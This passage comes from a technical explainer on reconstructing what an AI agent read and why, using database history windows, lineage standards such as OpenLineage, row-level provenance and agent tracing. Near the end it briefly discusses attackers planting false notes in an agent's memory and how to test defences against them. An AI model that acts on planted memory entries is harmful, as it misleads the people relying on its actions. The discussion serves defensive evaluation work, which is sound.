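Databases are also still working out how to handle changes to valid time. PostgreSQL's developers built a command for version 19 that changes a fact for part of its period and splits the row automatically. They withdrew it on 15 September 2026, about two months before the release. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) reproduces the fault with a racing driver's contract that runs from 2007 to 2013:

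- One session changes the team for 2007 to 2010 but has not yet committed the change.
- A second session tries to change the team for 2011. It finds the same row in use and waits.
- The first session commits. The original row now ends in 2010, and a new row covers the remaining years.
- The second session checks the original row again, finds that it no longer covers 2011, and cannot see the new row because that row did not exist when its command began.

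The second change is lost. PostgreSQL raises no error and reports only that the command updated zero rows. In a stock database, a correction to the count for 09:10 to 09:30 could have disappeared in the same way. Locking the rows first prevents the loss, but every programmer would have to remember to do it.

### Histories built outside the table

Some organisations build the history in a separate system. Change data capture (CDC) copies each change from the transaction log, the file where a database records every change so it can recover from a crash. For the stock field, the copy would contain an entry for the 12 and another for the later 1,200, each with its place in the log. To answer an "as of 09:14" query, a program finds the last entry for that field before 09:14.

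The copied changes may not last long. MSSQLTips' *Introduction to SQL Server Temporal Tables* explains that SQL Server's CDC typically keeps changes for a short time so that other systems can collect them, while temporal tables are meant to keep history much longer. Many companies send the changes on to Apache Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages. Administrators can have Kafka delete messages after a set time, or "compact" a stream, which eventually leaves only the latest message for each record. Compaction would eventually discard the 12 and keep the corrected 1,200.

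CDC also records changes to how the database stores its data, and these don't always correspond to events in the business. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* describes a command in a test version that merged two parts of a table and appeared in the change stream as insertions with no matching deletions. An auditor reading that stream would have seen new stock counts on a day when nobody had counted stock. In August, the developers removed that command too.

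With event sourcing, the events are the primary record, and programs calculate the current count from them. The stock case might produce the events "counted 1,200", "copying job reported 12" and "corrected to 1,200, boxes mistaken for pieces". A program answers the "as of 09:14" query by replaying every event up to 09:14. Because programs only add events, the 12 stays in the record, and the correction can include a reason, which an ordinary update to a stock field cannot store.

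Event sourcing has its own weaknesses. An event contains only what its designers thought to include. The code that turns events into a count also changes over time, so today's code might calculate a different count for 09:14 from the one the agent received. And agents would usually read a summary table that another program builds from the events, and this table can lag behind the events.

Companies often copy operational data into much larger tables for analysis. Apache Iceberg and Delta Lake, two common formats for these tables, store data in files that never change once written. Each update adds new files and a new list of the files that now make up the table. Each list defines a numbered snapshot of the whole table. An "as of 09:14" query finds the last snapshot from before 09:14 and reads the files on its list. Google's data warehouse BigQuery works in a similar way with blocks of storage.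 Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe* explains that changing a single cell often makes BigQuery write a new version of the entire block that contains it.

Snapshots miss everything that happens between updates. If a program copied the stock table into Iceberg every hour, the 09:00 and 10:00 snapshots would both contain 1,200. The "as of 09:14" query would return the 09:00 figure without warning, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the agent had invented the 12. Clean-up jobs also delete old snapshots to save space, and after that an auditor can't use a snapshot number to retrieve the data.

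### How far back each store can go

The history window is how long a data store can still return a version of a record after overwriting it. The table gives the window for six widely used stores. The figure for Spanner, Google's distributed database, comes from Google Cloud's *Point-in-time recovery (PITR) overview*, and the figures for the data warehouse Snowflake come from Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel*.

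| Store | Default window | Longest window |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | None | None without triggers or an extension |
| Spanner | 1 hour | 7 days |
| Snowflake | 1 day | 1 day on Standard Edition, 90 days on Enterprise Edition and above |
| BigQuery | 7 days | 7 days |
| SQL Server, temporal tables | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| MariaDB, system-versioned tables | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

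SQL Server and MariaDB keep earlier versions of rows only for tables where someone has switched this feature on, and administrators can delete the history. MariaDB's documentation lists forensic analysis as a typical use, along with complying with laws that require companies to store data for a number of years.

The other windows are mostly too short for an audit. With Spanner's default, an "as of 09:14" query stops working at about 10:14 the same morning. The auditor who arrives a month later would find the 12 in a SQL Server or MariaDB history, or in Snowflake if the company had set a window longer than a month. Among the stores with a fixed limit, only Snowflake's longest settings would cover the 72 days Anthropic took to discover the false police tip.

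Google and Snowflake designed these windows mainly for recovering from accidents, which people tend to notice quickly. After BigQuery's window closes, Google keeps the data for seven more days in fail-safe storage, where nobody can query it. The customer has to ask Google support for access and then restore the whole table. Snowflake also moves expired data into a fail-safe store that customers cannot query.

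An organisation that learns of an incident in time can often keep the overwritten data from expiring. Raising Snowflake's window from 10 to 20 days keeps everything still inside it for another 10 days, but does not bring back what has already expired. BigQuery's window cannot exceed seven days, so the organisation would have to save a separate table snapshot. Cutting Snowflake's window from 10 days to 1 makes the nine older days of data inaccessible, and an administrator trying to save on storage could do this without realising that someone needed the data.

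Even within the window, the auditor may not see the record as the agent saw it. Snowflake shows old data under the table's current structure. Suppose the agent misread a field named "stock", which contained boxes, and someone renamed it "stock_boxes" after the incident. A query for the old data would show 12 under the new name, making the agent's mistake look much stranger than it was. BigQuery's time travel also does not restore a table's metadata, such as its description. Spanner does better because it keeps old versions of the table's structure as well as its data.

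An auditor who can read a live BigQuery table may still be unable to query its old versions. Google Cloud requires a special permission to query a table's history if the table has ever had rules about who may see which rows.

### When the time of a read points to the wrong version

So far the auditor has only had to request the version current at 09:14. But the times in the agent's log and the database's history often don't reflect the same sequence of events, so that request may return the wrong version.

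A database may date a change to a moment when other programs could not yet see it. SQL Server stamps each row version with the time its transaction began. If the faulty job started its transaction at 09:10 and finished at 09:16, the history would show 12 from 09:10. But other programs normally cannot see a change until its transaction is complete, so an agent that received an answer at 09:14 would normally have received 1,200. The "as of 09:14" query would then return 12, which the agent never saw. MariaDB's *System-Versioned Tables* warns that a row can become visible hours after a long transaction inserted it, and that this might be crucial for forensic analysis. For only one of its storage engines, MariaDB offers a history based on transactions, which returns exactly what a new connection would have seen.

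Clocks are another source of error. The agent's log uses its own machine's clock, while the history uses the database server's. A difference of a few seconds matters only if the read fell close to a write, but agents often read a record just after something changes, because the change triggered them. Time zones can cause larger errors. SQL Server records its times in UTC, which is an hour behind British summer time. For a warehouse in Leeds in July, an auditor who enters the local time, 09:14, will get the version from 10:14 local time, after the correction.

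Many companies also run replicas, extra copies of a database that take some of the load and can fall behind the original. Suppose the purchasing agent reads from a replica that is five minutes behind. At 09:14 it receives the count from 09:09, which is 1,200. At 09:33 it receives 12, although the original has been correct for three minutes. An auditor who checks the original "as of 09:33" finds 1,200, which doesn't explain why the agent placed an order then. In MariaDB, the history on the two machines can also differ, because one setting makes a replica stamp its history rows with its own clock.

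Caches and search indexes cause the same trouble. AI agents often find documents through a vector index, which stores passages of text as lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. If someone edits a wiki page on Tuesday and the index still holds Monday's text, an agent that searches on Wednesday may act on Monday's text, while the wiki's history shows Tuesday's. Some systems use the index only to find the page and then fetch the live text, so the agent may read a page that was selected for words no longer on it. Amazon blamed an outdated wiki for its March incident, but an outdated index of a correct wiki could have produced the same bad advice.

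An agent may also read several records at different times during a run, such as the stock at 09:14, the supplier's price at 09:20 and the open orders at 09:31. No single "as of" time reproduces that combination, and by 09:31 the stock count has changed.

### Recording the version with the read

The solution is for the software that performs the read to log which version it received. The right identifier depends on the store.

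For an Iceberg or Delta Lake table, the snapshot number in an agent's trace identifies the version the agent read. Snowflake gives every query an ID and accepts that ID in place of a time in requests for past data. If the trace includes the ID of the agent's query, an auditor can see the table as it was for that query without relying on the agent's clock.

An ordinary database can identify a version by its log position, the number that marks a place in the transaction log. Log positions rise with every change, and replicas use them to track how far they have caught up. If the agent's trace contains the position its replica had reached, the auditor knows which changes the agent could have seen, however far behind the replica was. PostgreSQL (2026) added a WAIT command in version 19, which makes a replica wait until it has reached a given position. A program that has just corrected a count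 can pass the position of its correction to the agent, which can then wait to read until the replica reaches that position. This guarantees that the data includes the correction, but the replica may have moved further ahead by then, so the software should still log the position at the time of the read to identify the version.

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the data it received. Any change to the data produces a different fingerprint, so an auditor can check whether a saved copy matches what the agent read. This works for almost any source, including web pages and passages from a vector index, which may have no version number. An auditor normally can't work out the contents from the fingerprint alone, but a stock count is an exception because a laptop could try every number up to a million within seconds and find the one that matches.

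Unlike version numbers, hashes can't distinguish between two versions with the same content. The count of 1,200 from 07:00 and the count of 1,200 from 09:30 have the same hash, despite their different origins. To find out which program wrote the value the agent read, the auditor still needs a log position or a version number, preferably one that also appears in the history of writes.

Version numbers can help prevent harm as well as explain it. The purchasing system could reject the agent's order if the stock count's version number has changed since the agent read it. AWS's automation lacked this kind of check when it wrote its changes. The check would catch a correction made while the agent was comparing suppliers, but in the stock case it would have helped only if the agent had still been working at 09:30.

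Snapshot numbers, query IDs and log positions are pointers to data that has to be stored separately. If a company stores its agent traces for a year but its BigQuery tables have a seven-day window, most of the pointers in those traces refer to data that can no longer be retrieved. For small values such as a stock count, the simplest fix is to copy the value into the trace next to its version number. When an agent's query covers millions of rows, the company has to preserve the snapshot for as long as it keeps the trace.

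## How do lineage tools follow a value back to its source?

If the agent's trace contains the 12 and the version of the row it came from, the auditor knows what the agent read but not why the stock field held that number, which is the third audit question. Most lineage tools can provide only a rough answer because they record which programs read and write which tables. A smaller group of systems, mostly from research, can trace individual rows.

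### Three ways to collect lineage

The 09:10 job might have run this query, which copies the number of boxes into the column for pieces:

```sql
UPDATE purchasing.stock AS s
SET pieces = t.boxes
FROM warehouse.box_tally AS t
WHERE s.part = t.part;
```

The least intrusive way to get lineage is to read such code without running it. A parser splits the query into its parts and traces `pieces` back to `boxes`. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) presents a small Python library that does this for SQL, and argues that existing tools either slow queries down or don't trace columns accurately enough.

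Parsing a query cannot show whether or when it ran. Parsing also depends on the query's text having one clear meaning. For the query behind Cloudflare's outage, a parser would have produced the same lineage before and after the permission change that altered the results.

Alternatively, the software that runs a job can report the job's inputs and outputs as it works. Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026) describes this for Presto, an engine that runs SQL queries over data in other systems. Presto sends one event when someone submits a query and another when the query succeeds or fails. The later event includes the inputs, outputs and column lineage, because Presto doesn't have the final details of what the query read and wrote until then. This method records what actually ran, but only on software set up to send the events, which a script on an employee's laptop usually isn't.

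People can also declare lineage by hand. In a data catalogue, a searchable inventory of an organisation's data, an employee might enter that the price table comes from a supplier's monthly file. This covers links that no program reports. But a declared link describes where the data normally comes from, not where it came from at 09:10, and if the supplier changes its process, the link is out of date until someone edits it.

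### An OpenLineage event for the 09:10 job

Catalogues need to combine reports from many kinds of software, and OpenLineage is an open standard for the format of those reports. OpenLineage's *Object Model* defines three main entities:

- A *job* is a process that reads or writes data, such as a script that someone has scheduled to run every day.
- A *run* is one occurrence of the job, with its own ID. The daily script has a new run each day.
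- A *dataset* is a discrete collection of data. In a database, it should be a table.

A run normally sends at least two events, one at the start and one at the end, and the later event adds to the earlier one. The copying job's final event could look like this, with some administrative fields left out:

```json
{
  "eventType": "COMPLETE",
  "eventTime": "2026-03-02T09:10:04Z",
  "run": {"runId": "0198d3a2-5c1e-7b44-9a0f-3e6d21c7b8f5"},
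  "job": {"namespace": "warehouse", "name": "copy_stock_counts"},
  "inputs": [{
    "namespace": "postgres://ops-db:5432",
    "name": "ops.warehouse.box_tally"
  }],
  "outputs": [{
    "namespace": "postgres://ops-db:5432",
    "name": "ops.purchasing.stock",
    "facets": {"columnLineage": {"fields": {"pieces": {"inputFields": [{
      "namespace": "postgres://ops-db:5432",
      "name": "ops.warehouse.box_tally",
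      "field": "boxes",
      "transformations": [{"type": "DIRECT", "subtype": "IDENTITY"}]
    }]}}}}
  }]
}
```

The `facets` block is optional. A facet is a named piece of extra information about a job, a run or a dataset, and software can add as many as it has data for. Some would help an auditor a great deal, including those that record the SQL text, the run that launched this one, the number of rows written, and the version of the job's source code, which matters if someone has fixed the bug since.

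The sample's only facet contains column-level lineage. OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* divides links between columns into direct and indirect. A direct link means the output value came from the input value, either unchanged (`IDENTITY`), after a calculation on one row (`TRANSFORMATION`) or by combining several rows (`AGGREGATION`). An indirect link means the input affected the result without supplying it, for example as a filter or a sort order. In the copying job, the query used the part numbers to match rows, so they have an indirect link to `pieces`, which the sample leaves out.

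The label `IDENTITY` is a clue to the fault, because a job that converted boxes to pieces would have multiplied by 100 and been labelled `TRANSFORMATION`. An auditor who noticed that a count of pieces was an unchanged copy of a count of boxes would have found the bug without seeing any data. But a job that multiplied by 10 by mistake would have had the same label as a correct one. The format has a free-text description field where software could put the formula, but the field is empty in OpenLineage's own example.

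Some links don't come from a run. A database view, for instance, is a saved query that looks like a table, and it depends on its source tables even when no job is running. *RunEvent-less Metadata Emission* (Obuchowski, 2022) proposed events that describe a job or a dataset on its own. The standard now has such events, and people can use them to publish links they have entered by hand.

### How a catalogue turns events into a graph

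A catalogue joins events wherever the output of one job is the input of another. The copying job's event lists the stock table as its output, so any job that reads that table continues the chain. If the purchasing agent's software also sent an event for each run, with the stock table as an input and the orders table as an output, the auditor could follow the graph from the order back to the box tally.

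The graph is only as detailed as the events used to build it. Google Cloud's catalogue accepts OpenLineage events and links columns as well as tables, but it ignores column lineage that lacks the `transformations` field. A company that omits this field could send column lineage for months before discovering that the catalogue has only table-level links. The catalogue also keeps events for a limited time. An auditor who arrives after it has deleted the March events can see only how data flows today, and somebody may have rewritten the job since then.

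Graphs can also contain false links. Without column lineage, a catalogue has to link every input of a job to every output. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, gives the example of a job that copies table A to table C and table B to table D. The event lists two inputs and two outputs, so the catalogue draws four links, two of them false. If the 09:10 job had also copied a supplier's price list into the price table, the graph would show the price list as a source of the stock count, and an auditor might waste time investigating it.

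Their remedy is a new facet in which the software records each link explicitly. Unlike the older format, it can also describe data that passes from one job to another in memory, with no table in between. They call the design experimental and expect the transition to take years, but OpenLineage's *Lineage Dataset Facet*, part of the documentation for version 1.53.0, already directs catalogues to use the new facet over the older column lineage where both are present.

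### The job but not the row

Suppose the stock table has 40,000 rows and three jobs write to it: the copying job, one that books in deliveries and one that deducts sales. Table-level lineage lists all three as possible sources of the 12. Column-level lineage also shows that the copying job takes `pieces` from `boxes`, but this applies to all 40,000 rows. Neither shows which run wrote the 12 in this row.

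Run events help because they include times. If the table keeps its own history, the auditor can see that the row changed to 12 at 09:10 and look for a run that was writing to the table at that moment. This works well when jobs run hourly and don't overlap. When several jobs write to the table every few seconds, the times alone leave more than one run that could have made the change.

A shared version number is better evidence than a time. OpenLineage has a facet that records a dataset's version if the store defines one, as Iceberg does with its snapshot numbers. If the agent's trace and a job's event contain the same snapshot number, the auditor knows which run created the version of the table the agent read. But a run that changes ten rows carries the other 39,990 over from the previous snapshot, so the auditor has to compare earlier snapshots to find the one where the 12 first appeared,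 then look up the run that created that snapshot.

For an ordinary database table, a simple remedy is to add a run ID column that every job fills in when it writes a row. An auditor can then use the ID to get from the 12 to the event above. This works only if every program that writes to the table also fills in the ID. A program that updated the count but not the ID would leave the previous writer's ID next to the new value.

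ProvSQL, an extension for PostgreSQL, can track writes without help from the jobs. According to ProvSQL's *Data-Modification Tracking*, it logs the text of each statement that inserts, updates or deletes rows, along with the time and the database user, and links the entry to every affected row. For the 09:10 write, it would have logged the query at the start of this section, including the faulty `SET pieces = t.boxes`. If the job had fetched the tally in a separate step and sent the database only `SET pieces = 12`, the log would identify the job's account but not the tally that the 12 came from. The feature is off by default, and ProvSQL's user guide, *Data Modification Tracking*, warns that it is still experimental in performance and in the operations it supports.

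### Why, where and how

So far the agent has looked up one row, and the lineage of a lookup is just that row. Agents also run queries that combine many rows. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for every part that has at least one customer order larger than the stock. The database has one stock row and two orders for a valve, labelled here with letters:

| Label | Table | Part | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
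| a | Stock | Valve | 12 |
| b | Customer orders | Valve | 300 |
| c | Customer orders | Valve | 500 |

The answer is a single row, "valve". Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed how to calculate an expression that records where such a row came from. The database carries the labels through the query and combines them at each step:

- The query joins stock rows to orders for the same part. Row a matches both b and c, and each match needs both of its rows, so the labels multiply. This gives a·b and a·c.
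- The query keeps only the matches in which the order is larger than the stock. Each match is multiplied by 1 if it passes and by 0 if it fails. Both 300 and 500 are above 12, so both pass.
- The query discards everything except the part name. The two matches become identical and merge into one row. Either would have been enough, so their expressions add up to a·b + a·c.

A product therefore means that both rows are needed, and a sum means that either is enough. To test the effect of removing a row, the auditor sets its label to 0 and the others to 1. Removing order b gives 1·0 + 1·1 = 1, so the valve stays in the answer, but removing stock row a gives 0, so the valve disappears. Setting every label to 1 gives 2, the number of ways the query can produce "valve".

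Correcting a row, however, is different from removing it. If the stock row had held 400, only order c would have exceeded that amount, but this can't be worked out from a·b + a·c because the comparison used the original value, 12. Finding the effect of a correction requires running the query again with the corrected value. Finding the effect on the agent's decision also requires testing the agent itself.

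Expressions of this kind are called how-provenance. Two older kinds leave more out. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished the source data that influenced whether a result exists from the place that a value came from:

| Kind | What it identifies | For the answer "valve" |
|---|---|---|
| Where-provenance | The cells from which the query copied the value | The part name in row a |
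| Why-provenance | Sets of rows that are enough to produce the result | {a, b} and {a, c} |
| How-provenance | The way the rows combined | a·b + a·c |

Where-provenance is nearly useless for this audit. The false record is the 12, but the query only used that number in a comparison and never copied it, so where-provenance points to the cell next to it, which correctly contains "valve". If the query had taken the part name from the orders table instead, the answer would have been the same, but where-provenance would have pointed to b and c and left out the stock row. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) shows the same effect with a query about travel agencies. Where-provenance does lead to the right cell when an agent simply looks up a count.

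How-provenance contains everything in why-provenance and also records whether a query used a row more than once. In the travel example, a query lists the cities where agencies offer tours, assuming that each agency offers some in its home city. BayTours is based in San Francisco and sells a cable car tour there. If t is the agency's row and u is the tour's, the expression for San Francisco is t² + t·u, because one way to derive the answer uses the agency's row twice. Why-provenance records only {t} and {t, u}, which is usually enough for an auditor who only wants to know which rows could have mattered.

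All three kinds work poorly for totals. If the agent asks for the combined stock of 10,000 parts, the lineage of the answer is all 10,000 rows, and it would look the same whichever row was wrong. Ranking the rows by how much each affected the total requires other methods.

A row that is missing from the answer also has no expression. If the database had instead shown 1,200 valves when the shelf held 12, the valve would not have appeared in the agent's results, the agent would have ordered none, and the auditor would have no result to trace.

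### What row-level lineage costs

A database can track rows eagerly or lazily. An eager system carries the labels through the query as it runs and stores them with the result. A lazy system stores nothing extra and works out the lineage later from the query, its result and the source data. Cheney and colleagues point out that the lazy approach fails if the source data is no longer available. This rules it out for most audits of operational data, unless the store can still return the old versions.

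Eager systems pay with time and storage. Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, cite earlier slowdowns ranging from 20% to a factor of 10,000. They also ran their own comparison on a laptop with TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, using the database DuckDB. Each method had to check a simple rule about which source rows a result came from, so the figures cover tracking the rows and then checking the rule:

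| Method | How it works | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Adds the labels to the query as ordinary data | 2,000% to 75,000% on the worst queries |
| Modified engine | Changes DuckDB to log the movement of rows as it runs | 300% to 700% on its worst queries |
| Passant, their own system | Builds the rule into the query and never stores the labels | Near zero on all but one query |

With a 75,000% slowdown, a one-second query takes more than twelve minutes. Summers and Wu traced most of the slowdown to queries that combine many rows into a few totals. On a simple join, every method caused almost no slowdown.

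Passant is fast because it discards information that an auditor would want. It could stop a query from using stock rows that nobody had verified, but it would not record which rows the query did use. This may be the better trade-off for preventing harm, provided someone thought of the right rule in advance.

Query rewriting can add much less overhead than the table suggests. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) presents DataProv, which uses only standard SQL and so works on any ordinary database. In tests on TPC-H databases of 100 megabytes and 1 gigabyte, DataProv had the lowest overhead of the systems compared, and its overhead rounded to 0% for one group of queries on the smaller database. ProvSQL had the highest overhead on the smaller database, among the queries it could run. These results don't contradict Summers and Wu's,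 because their largest database was bigger than either of these and DataProv had no rule to check afterwards. The overhead depends mainly on the query, and it would be small for an agent that looks up a few rows at a time.

Companies seldom use these systems in production, and speed is only one reason. *Lineage Capture Trade-offs*, by Mohammed and Wu, compares ways of capturing lineage inside DuckDB and finds that the methods with less overhead require changes to the query planner or the engine itself, which few companies are willing to maintain. The labels can also take up more space than an organisation can spare for every query. *Cost-based Selection of Provenance Sketches for Data Skipping* (2025) avoids this by recording which blocks of a table contributed to a result instead of which rows. The auditor would get every row that contributed, along with some that did not.

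*Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (Lin, 2024) describes PredTrace, a lazy method that needs no changes to the engine. PredTrace turns a description of the suspect result, such as "part = valve", into conditions on the source tables, then searches those tables for matching rows. It returns results in seconds, up to ten times faster than earlier lazy methods. It may have to save intermediate results while the job runs to identify the exact source rows, and otherwise it may return too many.

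Researchers also haven't agreed on an expression for queries that subtract one set of rows from another, or for some that compare each row with its neighbours, and real reports contain many of both. Labels don't automatically follow data out of the database, so if row a moves to a finance system, someone has to make sure its label moves too. Companies that mostly want to know which reports will break if they change a column can find out from table and column lineage with much less effort.

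### Where lineage breaks

The lineage graph would probably miss the 09:30 correction. If a clerk typed it into a form, no job ran, so no OpenLineage event exists and the latest write in the graph would still be the 09:10 run. Someone who saw 1,200 in the field and looked up its source would conclude that the faulty job had written the right number. ProvSQL would catch the clerk's change because it tracks statements inside the database. But many business applications use one database account for all their users, and the log would then identify the application, not the clerk.

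Spreadsheets break the chain between a value and its source. Suppose a planner exports the stock table, adjusts some counts and uploads the file. The lineage tool treats the export and the upload as unrelated unless somebody declares the link, and even then there is no record of the planner's changes outside the spreadsheet. Buneman, Khanna and Tan warned in *Data Provenance* (2001) that provenance is typically lost when people copy, transcribe or transform databases, and most office software has done little to change that since.

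Data from another company usually arrives through an interface that supplies values without their history, so the lineage of a supplier's price begins with the request that fetched it. Obuchowski and colleagues' new facet can record what a job did with the response, such as adding up several figures, but not where the supplier got them. Cloudflare's customers had this problem when they received bot scores of zero. The remedy is more contractual than technical, because only the supplier can keep the earlier part of the record.

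Free text, such as a wiki page, is even harder to trace. Wikis generally keep every revision with its author and time, so an auditor can often find out who wrote a sentence and when, but the history may not show what the author based it on. Suppose an engineer reads in a configuration file that a service allows 200 connections and writes this on a wiki page. A year later, somebody lowers the limit to 50. No query connects the page to the file, so no lineage tool can flag the page as out of date, and an agent that reads it will still plan for 200. Amazon's outdated wiki may have become outdated in a similar way.

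A search index can store the page and revision that each passage came from, so an auditor can trace a passage the agent used back to its page. But agents increasingly write such pages as well as read them. An agent might combine three configuration files and a chat thread into one paragraph, and that step leaves no query for a lineage tool to parse because it happens inside the model.

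## What does an agent's own trace record, and what does it miss?

When an agent writes a paragraph from three configuration files and a chat thread, its own trace can record the model's inputs and outputs. How much it records depends largely on settings that developers choose before the run.

### One run, step by step

An AI model can't open a database by itself. A program around it, often called a harness, carries out the model's requests and sends back the results. The purchasing agent's run at 09:14 might go like this:

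1. The harness sends the model a prompt with its instructions, the target of 1,200 pieces and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with a request to run the tool `get_stock` for part V-204.
3. The harness runs the tool, which queries the stock table and returns 12.
4. The harness runs another tool, `read_memory`, which fetches a note from an earlier run naming the preferred supplier.
5. The harness calls the model again with everything so far, and the model requests an order for 1,188 pieces.
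6. The harness runs `place_order`, and the supplier receives the order.

A full trace would contain the 12 twice, once as the tool's result and once as part of the input to the second model call. The two copies can differ, because some harnesses shorten or reformat long results before passing them on. If they differ, the model's input is better evidence of what the agent acted on.

### What OpenTelemetry leaves out by default

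OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for software to report its own activity. A trace in its format consists of spans, one per operation, each with a start time, an end time and named fields. The project's conventions for generative AI define the fields for model calls, searches and tool calls, so monitoring products from different companies can read the same trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, user messages or model outputs unless someone opts in. Tool arguments and tool results are also opt-in. For the 09:14 run, this gives:

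| Step | Default trace | Only if someone opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) | Instructions and the target of 1,200 |
| First model call | Model name, settings, time | The request to look up the stock |
| Stock lookup | `get_stock`, call ID, time | Part number and the result, 12 |
| Memory read | `read_memory`, call ID, time | The note about the supplier |
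| Second model call | Model name, settings, time, number of tokens | Everything the model received, and its request to order |
| Action | `place_order`, call ID, time | The quantity, 1,188, and the supplier's reply |

An auditor would learn from the default trace that the agent looked up some stock and then ordered something, but the trace doesn't include the 12 or the 1,188.

OpenTelemetry's reasons are that such content is often large and sensitive, and that companies may need separate access rules for it. These are good reasons to leave out customers' messages, but a stock count is neither large nor private, so a company could capture the results of stock lookups without the messages.

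For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. It doesn't yet define a common format for these references. Sampling can cause further losses, since many companies keep only a fraction of their traces to save money. OpenTelemetry advises uploading the content whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so the content may survive without the trace needed to interpret it.

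Since that document was written, OpenTelemetry has moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository, according to its page *Moved*. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the AI infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026. On 21 August the new repository had no official release and its status was still "Development", so field names could change. The repository covers memory operations, planning and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Under the MCP conventions, the agent's software can pass the trace's ID to the tool's server, so that spans from both sides are linked in one trace. Content capture is still opt-in.

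Companies are adopting the format anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export for Claude agents as a public beta in October 2026. But developers still have to add tracing code to each agent framework, which takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents plan and write this code. A program called Weaver checks the resulting spans against the conventions, and engineers review the work. This kind of check catches a misnamed field, but it can't flag a missing record version unless the conventions require one.

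### PROV-AGENT and the metal printer

Spans show which operation ran inside which other operation. They don't necessarily show which data passed from one to the next. PROV-AGENT, the tracking system that Souza and colleagues built for scientific computing, extends the W3C's PROV model to include those links. Its main classes would fit the stock case as follows:

| Class | PROV type | Example |
|---|---|---|
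| `AIAgent` | Agent | The purchasing agent |
| `AgentTool` | Activity | One run of `get_stock` |
| `AIModelInvocation` | Activity | One call to the model |
| `Prompt`, `ResponseData` | Entity | The text sent to the model, and its reply |
| `DomainData` | Entity | The count of 12, the order for 1,188 |
| `Task` | Activity | The 09:10 copying job |

Other classes describe the model and its settings, where each task ran, and how much computing power it used. The last row of the table distinguishes PROV-AGENT from most agent tracing. The copying job and the purchasing agent would be in one graph, so an auditor could go from the order to the box tally without changing systems. Both must run under the same capture software, which is easier in a laboratory than in a company where different teams own them.

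A developer captures tool calls by adding one line above the tool's code. The software then saves the arguments and returned value of every call. Model calls go through a wrapper that saves the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. If a tool relied on a model call, the software links the two with PROV's *wasInformedBy*. For `get_stock`, the software would save "V-204" and 12, but not which table the tool queried, because the table is neither an argument nor a returned value.

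Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, and a physics model running on a supercomputer predicts the consequences of several possible settings for the next layer. An evaluation program scores the settings, and an AI agent sends the scores to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which chooses a setting. The choice for one layer is part of the input for the next, so one error can affect the rest of the print.

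An auditor can use the resulting graph to answer the four questions Souza and colleagues started with, such as where faulty data originated and how it spread. The auditor can also look up the scores the agent chose from for a given layer, the agent's stated reasoning, and the prompt and response behind a surprising decision.

This was a demonstration and did not measure accuracy. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the researchers used a workflow that mimicked the printer's. They did not plant errors to count how often the queries led to them, and they report no figures for how much the tracking slowed the work.

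The complete lineage of a decision could also be too large to be useful. Because each decision uses the one before it, the lineage of the decision for layer 900 includes 899 earlier decisions and the sensor data behind them. The graph would contain the source of an error, along with thousands of unrelated records.

### Rebuilding the links from a log

PROV-AGENT has to be in place before the run. An auditor who arrives afterwards may have only a list of events in time order. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, present a prototype that tries to recover the links from such a list:

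- It extracts identifiers from each tool result, such as file names, web addresses and ID numbers.
- It adds a link wherever a later call's arguments contain one of those identifiers.
- It marks weaker matches, such as a shared value or search term, as candidates.
- A language model suggests changes to the draft graph, and the software accepts only those that refer to existing items and respect the order of events.

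AgentTrails keeps exact matches, candidates and the language model's changes distinguishable, so an auditor can disregard the less reliable ones.

In one demonstration, an agent calculated a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The recovered graph showed that one constant was calculated from several separate quantities and then reused in two later calculations. The log listed the same calls in sequence but didn't show which depended on which.

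The stock case would be harder. The lookup returned 12 and the order was for 1,188, so the two calls have no quantity in common. Both contain the part number, but so would a price lookup for the same part. Linking calls by part number would connect the order to both lookups without showing which one determined the quantity. The language model might infer the link from the fact that 1,200 minus 12 is 1,188, but that would still be a guess.

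Nobody yet knows how many real links AgentTrails misses or how many false ones it adds. Checking this requires traces with known links, and Wu and colleagues point out that no benchmark provides them. They have labelled 234 links in 10 traces by hand and call the early results promising, but give no figures for them.

### How much a recorded link is worth

Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on tracing agents. They started from 15 well-known works, followed citations backwards and forwards, and kept mainly those that record, connect, restrict or evaluate the intermediate steps of a run. They screened the works without an independent second reader and describe the collection as curated, not exhaustive. Seventeen of the works are preprints without peer review, and many of these concern runtime controls and monitoring, where the survey found the sharpest gaps.

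Their central distinction is between influence and evidential support. A record influences an action if it helped cause it, and supports the action if its contents justify it. Suppose the purchasing agent's memory contains a false note about a coming price rise. The note could cause a large order without justifying it. Conversely, a price list could justify the agent's choice of supplier even if the agent made that choice for some other reason.

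The distinction affects how to test defences against false notes that an attacker plants in an agent's memory. If the agent rarely retrieves the false note, blocking it may hardly change how often the agent completes its tasks, so measuring only task completion could make a good defence look useless. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether the defence detects the note's influence.

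They also classify links by how they came to be in the record:

| Origin | Where the link comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
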